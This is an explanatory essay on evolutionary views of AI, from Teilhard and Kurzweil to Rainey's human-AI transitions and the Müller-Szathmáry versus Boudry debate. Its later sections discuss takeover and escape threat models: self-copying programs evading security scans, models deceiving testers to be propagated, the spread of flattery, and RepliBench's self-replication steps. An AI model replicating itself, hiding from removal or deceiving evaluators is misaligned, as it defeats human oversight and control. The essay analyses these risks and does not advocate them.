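Writers described evolution as progress towards a higher mind long before there were computers. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's book *The Phenomenon of Man* was published in 1955, after his death. He believed that matter had given rise to life and life to thought, that human thought now formed a layer around the Earth, and that the process would end in an "Omega Point" of unified consciousness. His sequence resembles the six epochs quite closely, although he expected the final union to be with God.

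The biologist Julian Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he called on humanity to transcend itself. He thought evolution on Earth now continued mainly through human culture. But Huxley had helped to unite Darwin's theory with genetics and did not believe nature had a purpose. He thought people could direct their further evolution only by choosing their own aims.

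Kurzweil goes further than Huxley, writing in passages Gray quotes that the purpose of the universe is "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge" and that evolution moves inexorably towards a conception of God. Gray finds that the idea of a spark of mind escaping a mortal body recalls Gnosticism and some kinds of Christianity, and that the idea of a date on which history breaks off recalls the apocalypse. He thinks that what Kurzweil presents as science is largely a mixture of ideas from mystical speculation.

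Gray concedes that these affinities do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments. A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true. The resemblance may help to explain why the scheme appeals to people, but their hopes do not affect how fast the price of computing falls, and their motives are not evidence about the number of transistors on a chip. The criticism also does not apply to Good's argument or the research-production model, because neither includes a claim about the destiny of the universe.

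Kurzweil makes some claims that no measurement could support, such as that the purpose of the universe is greater intelligence. His claim that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months can be checked against price lists. A graph that includes both bacteria and personal computers can make the claim about the universe's purpose look like a consequence of the claim about computing power.

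## Rainey's argument that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Kurzweil never says what a merged human and machine would pass on to its offspring. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey starts from that question in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. He asks what it would take for a person and an AI device to evolve as one unit, as happened with the two microbes that formed the first cell with a nucleus. Because this merger is evolutionary, it requires neither implants nor shared thoughts. Human-device pairs would have to meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, and Rainey thinks a simple social rule could bring this about.

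### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Biologists classify transitions in individuality by whether the partners are related. In a *fraternal* transition, relatives stay together, as when the single-celled ancestors of animals divided and their daughter cells remained in a group. In an *egalitarian* transition, unrelated partners join, as when an archaeon and a bacterium gave rise to cells with nuclei.

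When closely related cells form a group, any cell that starts a new group carries the old group's genes, so heredity is almost automatic, but the cells still have to evolve a way of reproducing as a group. In an egalitarian transition, both partners can already reproduce, but nothing makes them do it together. For example, when a host cell with a helpful bacterium inside it divides, a daughter cell may inherit the host's genes but not the bacterium.

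Selection can't build on a partnership that breaks up so easily. If one daughter in ten receives a descendant of the parent's bacterium, only one granddaughter in a hundred still has it. Even if 95 per cent receive it in each generation, only about 60 per cent of the lineages still have it after ten generations. Shared heredity is therefore the hard part of an egalitarian transition, and it has evolved in various ways. Genes that once copied themselves separately became joined on one chromosome, and the bacterium came to live inside its host.

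Explanations of either kind can also be circular. Because group reproduction is complex, they may attribute it to natural selection among groups, which requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey avoids this problem with ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a group vary, reproduce and inherit as a unit before it can do so by itself.

### Reeds and mats

Rainey's main illustration is a pond full of single-celled organisms that need oxygen. Oxygen is plentiful only at the surface, and the cells can grow there only if they attach to one of the reeds scattered across the pond. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat around the stem. When a mat gets too heavy, it collapses, and a cell from another reed's mat drifts over and starts a new one in its place.

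These mats meet the Darwinian conditions even though no cell has evolved an ability to form a group. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When the mat on one reed collapses, a mat elsewhere has the chance to reproduce. Each new mat grows from a single cell of an old one, so it resembles the old one.

Selection now works on two timescales. Within a mat, the cells that divide fastest take over. But a mat of fast-dividing cells may collapse early, while slower-growing cells that produce more glue can hold a mat together longer. Suppose a fast-growing mat lasts ten days and seeds one empty reed, while a slow-growing mat lasts thirty days and seeds three. The fast mats only replace themselves, while the slow ones triple every month. Over many collapses, the pond fills with cells that are worse at competing with their neighbours but better at keeping a mat alive.

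If this continues, Rainey expects mats to evolve their own life cycle, in which some cells stay and others disperse. Bacteria have evolved such cycles in laboratory experiments. Once the mats can maintain the cycle without the reeds, biologists say the mats have *endogenised* it, meaning that a cycle their surroundings used to impose has become a feature of the organism.

### The experiment with red and green bacteria

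The pond is a thought experiment about a fraternal transition. For egalitarian transitions, Rainey reports a real experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in making a red or a green fluorescent protein. They put equal numbers of each strain into 60 small wells on a plastic plate. An evenly mixed community looked yellow.

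Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each into a fresh well, which brought the number back to 60. They did this for 35 cycles under two regimes, one in which they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and another in which they chose 30 at random.

When communities were chosen at random, green cells had completely taken over every community by the end because they grew slightly faster. Sampling alone would have changed the colours much more slowly, since a sample of 100 cells from an even mix contains between 40 and 60 red ones about 96 per cent of the time. But a growth advantage compounds, so if green cells had outgrown red ones by 20 per cent in each cycle, an even mix would have become about 590 green cells for each red one after 35 cycles. When communities were selected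 for yellow, they stayed close to an even mix.

The experiment shows that selection among communities can overcome selection among the cells inside them, even when the partners do nothing for each other, but it does not show the partners evolving shared heredity. The communities stayed yellow because the experimenters kept discarding those that didn't, as a breeder would. Rainey only predicts that the bacteria would in time evolve interactions that kept the communities yellow without the experimenters' help.

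That prediction rests on a mathematical model. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020), Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, including Rainey, simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells. Each community began with 15 cells, and in each generation the 200 communities furthest from an equal mix of red and blue died out. The cells' growth rates and effects on one another could mutate.

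A sample of 15 cells from an even community contains between 6 and 9 red ones only about 70 per cent of the time, so at first offspring often failed to resemble their parents. Red cells also grew faster, and for a few tens of generations most communities were too red. The cells then evolved to limit one another's numbers, which returned a community founded with an uneven mix to purple as it grew. Offspring thus inherited a way of growing that restored the parent's colour. The average community reached the target colour by about generation 7,000.

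### A device that children inherit

Rainey considers a fraternal transition in humans practically impossible. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them from having children outside their group, and split any group that met some target. The groups would reproduce, but their members would be genetically mixed and would gain by breaking the rules, so someone would have to enforce the rules forever. The groups might hold together without enforcement if a single woman bore all the children, like a queen bee. Rainey calls the chance of this infinitely remote and the result "truly horrific".

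People and AI devices are a more promising pair because they don't have to be related. Rainey points out that phones already affect whom people meet, how they look after their health and where they travel, all of which can influence how many children they have. AI that learns from its user will have larger effects and will differ from one user to the next.

People reproduce and devices do not, so Rainey has people reproduce the devices. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and required parents to copy its contents onto a new one for each child. The four questions about evolution would then have answers:

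- *What varies?* Pairs of a person and a device, because people differ and each device has adapted to its user.
- *What reproduces?* The pair, since every birth brings a new person and a new copy of the software.
- *What do offspring inherit?* Genes from the parents, together with what a parent's device has learned.
- *What does selection favour?* Pairs that leave more children than other pairs do.

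For example, a mother's device might have learned to recognise the early signs of an illness common in her family. Her daughter's device would start with that ability. If it kept more of the daughter's children alive, the family and this version of the software would both become more common.

At first, the device would depend completely on people, while people could manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people depend on their devices too, until the law is no longer needed to keep the two together. He sees little difference in principle between such a pair and the early stages in the evolution of cells with a nucleus.

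It would matter whether a child's device was copied from one parent or both. Animals usually inherit mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, from the mother alone. Rainey thinks that if they came from both parents, rival mitochondria would conflict inside the offspring and harmful mutations could spread, so he expects copying devices from one parent to work best. But a device copied only from mothers would reach a woman's grandchildren only through her daughters, so selection could favour software that helped daughters at the expense of sons. Rainey is more worried that a state or a religious group could deliberately alter what parents pass on to serve its own aims.

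One objection is that Rainey's argument would also apply to hammers. Good tools help people survive, their designs pass from one generation to the next, and people come to depend on them. Rainey accepts most of this and thinks other tools are also worth studying this way. But he answers that AI can learn from a person and respond in real time, so mutual dependence could develop much faster.

His answer explains why the process would be faster with AI but not why it would be different in kind. A better reason is that AI devices could vary more between families. A hammer retains almost nothing from its owner, so a law requiring parents to copy their hammers would produce families with nearly identical hammers and leave little variation for selection to act on. A device that has adapted to one family for decades could differ from the neighbours' device in thousands of ways.

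### Three routes to a human–AI individual

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg returned to the idea in an opinion piece for PNAS, the opening of which is reprinted in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system spread across the world's institutions, rather than a device in each family. The system advises people, learns from them and changes its own code in response. Although it doesn't reproduce, they argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, they could become an integrated evolutionary individual on which selection acts as a whole.

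*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs that he and Hochberg see. AI systems influence people's choice of partner and their access to jobs and education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. And living without AI may become harder as people use it to remember, decide and coordinate.

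All these are signs of dependence, but things that depend on each other don't necessarily reproduce as a unit. A city depends on its power station, for example, but the two don't produce offspring together. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, a 2025 critique of attempts to apply the theory to societies, accepts that no individual or small group could now replicate a modern society's technology and institutions alone, but argues that this does not make the society a unit that reproduces.

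Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is stricter about reproduction than the piece with Hochberg. In an *autogenic* transition, a lineage produces a new component from within and then makes it part of what parents pass on. AI would be such a component because people made it, whereas the bacterium that became part of the first cell with a nucleus had lived independently.

Cancers that spread between animals are the clearest evidence that one lineage can give rise to another in this way. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish carry tumours that began as an animal's own cells and now pass from one host to another as separate evolving populations. These tumours harm their hosts and have not become part of them. In experiments with bacteria, however, mutant cells that at first exploited a group later became the seeds of new groups. Neither case involves a manufactured object,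 so although they show that the general pattern is possible, AI may not follow it.

The 2026 paper sets out three routes by which humans and AI might come to evolve together:

| Route | What reproduces | What offspring inherit | Where selection acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that makes no copies of itself | People only | Human genes and culture | On people, in surroundings that the AI shapes |
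| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with humans | People and AI, each in its own way | The traits of each partner | On the partnership, if the partners' descendants stay together |
| AI that parents pass on to their children | The pair of person and AI | Human genes and a copy of the parents' AI | On the pair |

A lasting AI system could greatly affect human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. Its developers retrain it and keep the changes that work, so it improves without having offspring. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. A child grows up with the same system her parents used, much as she grows up in the same climate, and no new system is created when she is born. If everybody shares one system, there are also no rival combinations of people and AI for selection to act on. Rainey concludes that such systems remain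 "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality".

He allows for one borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Selection would then favour people who fitted in with that system. According to Bownds, the opinion piece by Rainey and Hochberg also suggests possible competition between cultures that have each absorbed a different AI. That would supply the missing variation, but the winning culture usually spreads into its rival's territory without leaving daughter cultures.

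The other two routes lead to combinations that reproduce. In one, AI lineages that copied themselves with variations could evolve even without human partners, and they would join with humans as the two ancient microbes joined with each other. Their interests might conflict with people's, so the partnership would need some way of punishing or avoiding bad partners. In the other, AI is passed from parent to child, so it starts inside the human family and doesn't need to be able to copy itself. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He thinks both routes could end with the reproduction of people and AI tied together.

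Rainey's confidence seems to have fallen. In 2023 he called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release on the later paper, *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), says the paper "does not predict that this will happen" and only clarifies how people could recognise it. The release also announced a workshop on the topic in Plön, Germany, for November 2026.

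### Humans in the position of mitochondria

In every known transition, the parts have lost some of their independence. Cells in an animal's body divide as the body's development requires, and most leave no descendants after the animal dies. The archaeon and the bacterium that together formed the cell with a nucleus also ended up in very different positions. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome.

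Rainey argues that people could end up like mitochondria, as an essential but subordinate part of a larger individual. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined individual depends on how well it reproduces, not on which part came first. If combinations of humans and AI left more offspring when AI coordinated information, development and reproduction than when people did, the AI-coordinated combinations would replace the others.

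The argument shows that human control isn't guaranteed, but not that AI control is likely. In Rainey's example of inherited devices, people make the hardware, bear the children and do the copying. The AI could take over only if human-AI pairs that gave it more control had more surviving children, and a device that made its owner neglect her family would lead to fewer.

Rainey's other example is a business. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, it could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one, and market competition could favour the companies that produced the most successful copies. These companies would probably hire and keep people who followed the AI's instructions.

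This process could run much faster than one that depends on human births, and it requires no new law. But it fits the comparison with mitochondria less well than Rainey suggests. Mitochondria reproduce only inside cells, so their descendants survive only if the cell's descendants do. An employee's children don't inherit her job, and if the company fails she can work elsewhere. The new business inherits the old one's AI system and the roles it assigns to people, but human families aren't part of that inheritance. Such a business might evolve, and might treat its staff badly, without humans and AI having become one biological lineage.

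### How far McShea's doubts carry over

In their introduction to the collection that includes Rainey's 2023 paper, Carmel and colleagues call attempts to picture a new human individual more speculative than other work on human transitions. Most claims of a human transition concern whole societies. Yohay Carmel's paper in the same collection, *Human societal development*, considers whether society is becoming an organism with people as its parts. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compares human societies with cells, animals and insect colonies and finds that they don't fit the same pattern. He doesn't claim to have proved that no transition has occurred, and he admits that most of his evidence is impressionistic. He says his reasons apply to any supposed transition, so it is fair to test them on humans and AI.

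One reason is that people belong to too many groups at once. Selection needs separate things to act on, and McShea counts something as separate if its parts interact much more with one another than with anything outside. A person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a profession, and none of these contains the others. This objection applies strongly to AI as people use it now, because someone may consult three chatbots in a day and each chatbot serves millions of other people. It applies much less to Rainey's device, which belongs to one person and has adapted to her.

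McShea also argues that societies mostly persist and grow instead of reproducing. Selection can favour an aspen that spreads across a hillside or a microbe that survives a drought in a dormant state, but complex adaptations come from selection among many offspring, which tests many variations at once. This objection does not apply to pairs of people and devices, because they would reproduce whenever people did. It does apply to a worldwide AI system that never copies itself, which supports Rainey's decision to leave such systems out. How far it applies to businesses that open branches depends on whether the branches are separate enough to succeed or fail on their own.

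In established evolutionary transitions, the parts specialise permanently. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, whereas McShea notes that a fireman occasionally becomes a piano player. People and AI already differ, so they could divide work between them without having to evolve different forms. But the division is easy to reverse at present. For example, a person who leaves navigation to her phone can learn to read a map.

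The last reason concerns what McShea calls a *complexity drain*. When selection acts on a whole, its parts tend to lose structures they no longer need, as mitochondria lost genes. Human brains have probably become somewhat smaller over the past few thousand years, but McShea doesn't consider this conclusive, and he notes that people are still physically able to survive alone in the wild. For humans and AI, a drain would be one of the better signs of a transition. Children would have to inherit the loss, and teaching them could not reverse it. Nobody has found a loss like this.

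McShea's doubts therefore count much more against the claim that people and AI are already becoming one individual than against Rainey's claim about what an inheritance rule would do.

### Slow generations and fast software

No such rule exists. Rainey observes that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, so a weak form of inheritance has begun. But children also install what their friends use and what their schools require, and they may leave everything behind when they change provider. According to the 2025 press release, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. This applies especially to the inherited device, because without such a rule the human-AI pair would have no reliable heredity.

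Even with a rule, selection on the pairs would be slow. Suppose mothers pass their device's contents to their children, and one version of the software leads its users to have 10 per cent more children than others. If 1 per cent of mothers have this version at first, it would take about 48 generations to reach half of them, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation.

The companies that make the software would not wait that long to update it. With monthly updates, a device would receive 300 in a human generation of 25 years. If each update replaced 1 per cent of the remaining inherited contents, about 5 per cent of what the device inherited would be left by the end of that generation. Every customer would also receive the same update, making the devices more alike and leaving less variation for selection to act on. Rainey's rule would therefore have to stop manufacturers from replacing the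 inherited contents, as well as require parents to copy them.

The model with red and blue cells suggests a similar difficulty. Seven thousand human generations would last about 175,000 years, though this is not a forecast, because the model's mutation rates and selection have nothing to do with human families. Software that learns could also find useful ways of cooperating without waiting for mutations. But if the learning happens within a person's lifetime and reaches everyone through updates, the improvement comes from engineering and culture, not from natural selection among pairs.

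The rule would also have to last until the partnership could survive without it. Rainey expects dependence to evolve until the scaffold is unnecessary, but Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, found that this doesn't always happen. They modelled cells that live in patches with limited food and can either divide or leave for another patch. When each cell had a fixed tendency to leave, that tendency evolved to suit the conditions the scaffold imposed, then changed back when the original conditions returned. When cells could sense crowding in their patch, they evolved group behaviour that remained after the same change.

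They found that a trait outlasts its scaffold only under three conditions. First, living with the trait and living without it must both be stable when there is no scaffold. Second, living without it must be unstable while the scaffold is in place. Third, the scaffold must last until the population has changed enough that selection will keep the trait. If a government enforced Rainey's rule for fifty years, the rule would last only two human generations. If people then did just as well by giving their children blank devices, the shared heredity would disappear once the law ended.

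### An evolutionary individual need not be a single mind

Even if human-AI pairs overcame all these obstacles and evolved as units, they might not think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes what reproduces as a unit from what thinks as a unit. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. An oak tree, for example, reproduces as a whole, but nobody supposes that its cells share a mind.

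Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between a person and an AI system:

| Level | What it involves | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing her mental habits | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI finds and organises information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Person and AI develop lasting routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's | Emerging |
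| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what both do next depend on their history together | Possible with some AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly keep and revise a record of events and use it in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

Frequent use does not by itself move a person up this scale. A driver may be lost without her navigation system, but it remains an external aid because it takes no part in how she remembers her life or decides what matters to her. According to Shi, evidence of the highest level would have to show that a person's recollections change the AI's record and that what the AI retrieves changes how she later remembers and reasons. The shared content would also have to carry over between language, perception, planning and emotion, and she would have to be able to correct it.

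Shi acknowledges that he chose to define a cognitive individual by how it organises what it represents. Other theories of mind put more weight on the body or on action, and would set its boundaries differently. But the distinction doesn't depend on his criterion, and it shows that Kurzweil and Rainey describe different mergers. A childless woman whose memory and judgement had fused with an AI would have merged with it in Kurzweil's sense, but the combination would end when she died. A family that copied its devices from parent to child for fifty generations might meet all of Rainey's conditions, even if it used the devices for little more than a calendar and medical reminders.

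## The argument that AI systems could evolve on their own

Rainey acknowledged that AI systems that copy themselves could evolve even without human partners. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that such systems may soon exist. Szathmáry helped draw up the original list of major transitions. The three fear that AI could replace humans, or at least dominate them.

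In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. A whole system could therefore evolve, or only a part of it, such as the prompt that instructs it.

### How AI could meet the Darwinian conditions

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper at length and lists many of the systems it cites. They can be sorted by the condition they illustrate best:

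| Condition | What would meet it in AI | Work that Müller and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A person or a program copies, deploys or reuses a system | RepliBench, which tests whether a model could deploy itself and obtain resources |
| Variation | Changes to prompts, code or weights | Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which rewrite prompts, and AutoML-Zero, which alters short learning programs |
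| Heredity | A new version keeps its predecessor's prompts, code or weights | Adapters, merged models and inherited weights |
| Selection | People or programs copy some versions more than others because of how they perform | AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which test new code and build on what works |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and a merge combines the weights of several models. A prompt or an adapter can't copy itself, but Spiegelman's RNA also needed an enzyme to copy it.

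The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all four conditions inside a test environment. It keeps an archive of agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code. In each round it picks one agent from the archive, has a language model produce a changed version, and tests it on programming problems. Successful versions join the archive and can become parents in later rounds. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing its successor. The machine therefore combines natural selection with the feedback loop that Good described.

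### Breeding and evolution in the wild

Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios in which AI could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with wheat. In an *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets a standard, and whatever spreads best becomes more common. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the breeder scenario, because its designers chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

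Their main example of the second is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites, which saved resources by using a neighbour's code to copy themselves. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, all without anyone designing them to do so. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem where things multiply, vary and inherit. "Selfish" here means only that a trait helps its bearer spread at the expense of others, and doesn't imply a wish to do harm.

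Tierra's programs never left the computers Ray gave them. If programs like these did spread beyond anyone's control, attempts to remove them would also select for the ones hardest to remove. Suppose 100 of a program's million copies can hide from a security scan, and a scan removes 99.9 per cent of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies survive alongside the 100 that can hide, so the share that can hide rises from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions, a second identical scan leaves a population in which 99 per cent can hide. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says human control over AI reproduction therefore has to be "absolute and complete".

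Software could also evolve much faster than bacteria, because it doesn't have to wait for mutations. If a function needs ten changes that are useless separately, and each occurs by chance in one copy in a thousand, only one copy in 10³⁰ will have all ten. Natural selection usually avoids this problem by building on intermediate stages that are useful in themselves, which takes many generations. But bacteria can also take a complete resistance gene from another species in one step. An AI agent could do something similar by adding working code from a public library to its own. It could also search for code that does a particular job, whereas a bacterium receives genes whether or not they help.

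AI systems can pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, and reserves "Darwinian" for selection among versions that already exist. A copy of an agent that has learned to get past a login page can start with that skill, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms. Inheriting learned skills would make an evolving system more capable, but it does not determine which traits spread, and selection could still favour the copies that were best at spreading.

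### Why the threat needs neither human-level AI nor an explosion

Müller and colleagues argue that an evolving AI could manipulate people long before it matched their intelligence. They cite the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals, including people, in ways that help it spread. Their other example is cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for the organisms already living there. The cyanobacteria did not compete by being cleverer, and they gained nothing from harming other organisms.

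A population can also grow explosively without an intelligence explosion. If a program copied itself once a week and every copy did the same, there would be more than a million after 20 weeks, even if no copy was more intelligent than the original. The copies would compete with people and with one another for computers and electricity. So the argument could be correct even if Thorstad is right that machine intelligence will grow slowly.

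The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that escaped programs could do damage but doubts that they could end civilisation. He thinks that would require a very fast takeoff, in which one system improved too quickly for anyone to respond. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares such programs to computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet decades of competition between virus makers and security companies have produced no catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

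The comparison with parasites holds only to the extent that AI depends on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out with them, and for now an AI program would stop running if nobody maintained the power stations and chip factories. AI systems that could maintain their own hardware would be more like cyanobacteria, which did not need the organisms they displaced, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still do all the maintenance. Boudry's argument against the danger of extinction is therefore strong for the near term but weaker for a future in which robots run the factories.

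### A possible major transition

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years of evolution. Müller and colleagues think AI may be the start of another because it stores and passes on information in new ways, through adapters and merges, and because groups of agents are beginning to work as higher-level units. The Brighter Side of News reports that they leave the question open because AI does not maintain itself and its developers' rules still limit how far it can evolve.

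The first reason given for expecting a transition is the better one. If software became a lasting population with its own heredity, it would change how evolving things store information, a change comparable to the origin of the genetic code. A group of agents would be a transition in individuality only if groups reproduced as groups. Ten agents might qualify if a program always copied them together with their division of labour intact, but not if each copied itself separately, however well they cooperated. Replacing humans would not in itself be a major transition, since one species can displace another without changing how life is organised.

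### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between developers would be enough for selfish AI to evolve, even if it never escaped into the wild. AI agents vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. New agents keep many traits of old ones, since developers adapt them from earlier versions and AIs can learn from one another. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace both humans and other AIs.

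Suppose two investment firms use AI to trade. One requires a person to approve every trade, while the other lets the AI act alone and makes more money because it is faster. The first firm must then relax its checks or lose its clients. Competition has moved both firms towards an AI that people can't control, even though neither wanted one.

The example shows why firms might hand decisions to AI, but not why the AI would be selfish. Selfishness would spread only if systems that resist being replaced did better commercially than systems that don't, and most customers would prefer a system they could switch off. Resistance to replacement might still spread as a side effect. For instance, a firm may keep a system for years because all its other software has come to depend on it, even though the system never does anything to protect itself.

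Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, published in 2025. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but argue that little can be inferred from this about which traits will spread. The more that people with foresight direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and the closest biological parallel is domestication. Dog breeders killed dogs that were aggressive towards people or prevented them from breeding. AI companies, regulators and customers similarly favour helpful, obedient systems.

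Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* says that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because many of them choose their own mates. The essay also notes that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. Domestication therefore produces what breeders want, which isn't necessarily safe for everyone else. This answers Hendrycks's claim that competition in general favours selfishness, but it doesn't show that AI will be harmless. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

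### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues thought the comparison with domestic animals was too reassuring. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping the farm, so centuries of breeding for milk did not weaken the farmer's control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what people rely on to control other species.

Boudry replied that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code, spend money and use the internet has many more ways to get out of control. The example therefore shows little about what a capable agent could do if it acquired such a drive.

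They also disagreed about models with open weights, which anyone can download, alter and share. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, because thousands of people select for different things, including virality and the ability to attack computers or evade filters. Boudry points out that domestication usually worked this way too, since no central programme produced medieval crops or most dog breeds. He argues that if someone breeds an AI for crime, the harm comes from that person's intentions, just as the harm from an addictive cigarette comes from the company that designed it.

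In July 2026 PNAS published a shorter version of his case under the title "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because developers increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, yet a million uses would cause about 100 disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk but notes that dog breeders also selected by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes.

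Deception is a harder case for Boudry. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people and could use this to gain the power to copy themselves. Boudry says language models only imitate deception, which they learn from human writing. A moth with false eyes on its wings spreads its genes by fooling birds, but he says a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In the earlier essay, he argued that evolution works against deception because companies retrain models that deceive. But if a company withdraws the models it catches deceiving and builds on the rest, a model's propagation depends partly on whether it fools its testers. This would favour undetected deception if the tendency to deceive passed from version to version, even if it began as imitation.

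### Who decides what is copied

Most of the disagreement is about who or what decides which AI systems are copied. Boudry thinks people still decide, so they can select for what they want. Müller and colleagues think people are losing this control, because people can't always tell what they are selecting and because software may start to copy itself.

*AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from KVAB, the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, says that selection among AI agents depends on how useful they are to users and how efficiently they work. Suppose a company lets customers choose between two versions of its model that differ mainly in how much they flatter people, and trains each new model from the more popular one. This is a useful test because people make all the choices without anyone choosing the overall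 result.

- *What varies?* The versions' weights and instructions, including the tendency to flatter.
- *What reproduces?* The version, when the company runs more copies of it or trains a successor from it.
- *What is inherited?* The weights that the successor starts from, and with them much of the old version's behaviour.
- *What is selected?* Whatever makes customers stay, which may include accuracy, low cost and flattery.

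If the flattering version starts with half the customers, and the ratio of its customers to the other version's grows by 5 per cent a month, it will have 64 per cent of all customers after a year and 85 per cent after three. Flattery would then have spread by natural selection, without any customer asking for more of it or any manager deciding to provide it. This example supports Müller and colleagues' point that breeding can go wrong.

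But the company can stop the process whenever it notices. OpenAI did so in 2025, when it withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. An owner can delete a flattering version even if it is popular, which is why Boudry calls such systems domesticated.

The owner's power to stop the process disappears in stages:

| Case | Who decides what is copied | How people could stop it |
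|---|---|---|
| A model that runs only on its company's computers | The company, influenced by customers | The company deletes it |
| A model with open weights | Everyone who downloads, alters or shares it | All of them would have to stop |
| A program that copies itself to other people's computers | Nobody | People would have to find and remove every copy |

Only the last case is evolution in the wild. In the second case, where model weights are open, people still make each choice, so Boudry is right that selection isn't blind. But no one can recall a model once its weights are released. That makes this case more dangerous than his comparison with medieval farmers suggests, since a farmer could stop planting a bad crop.

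### Evidence that AI can copy itself

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy once argued at a meeting that computers would evolve to succeed humans. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, which describes the conversation, argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

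The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested parts of the first ability with RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into steps such as renting computers, obtaining a model's weights, getting money and keeping a copy running. In results published in 2025, leading models could do many of the steps separately and were improving quickly, but they had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, so they did not show that a model could complete the whole sequence in the real world against people trying to stop it. The tests also predate the strongest current models, which may do better.

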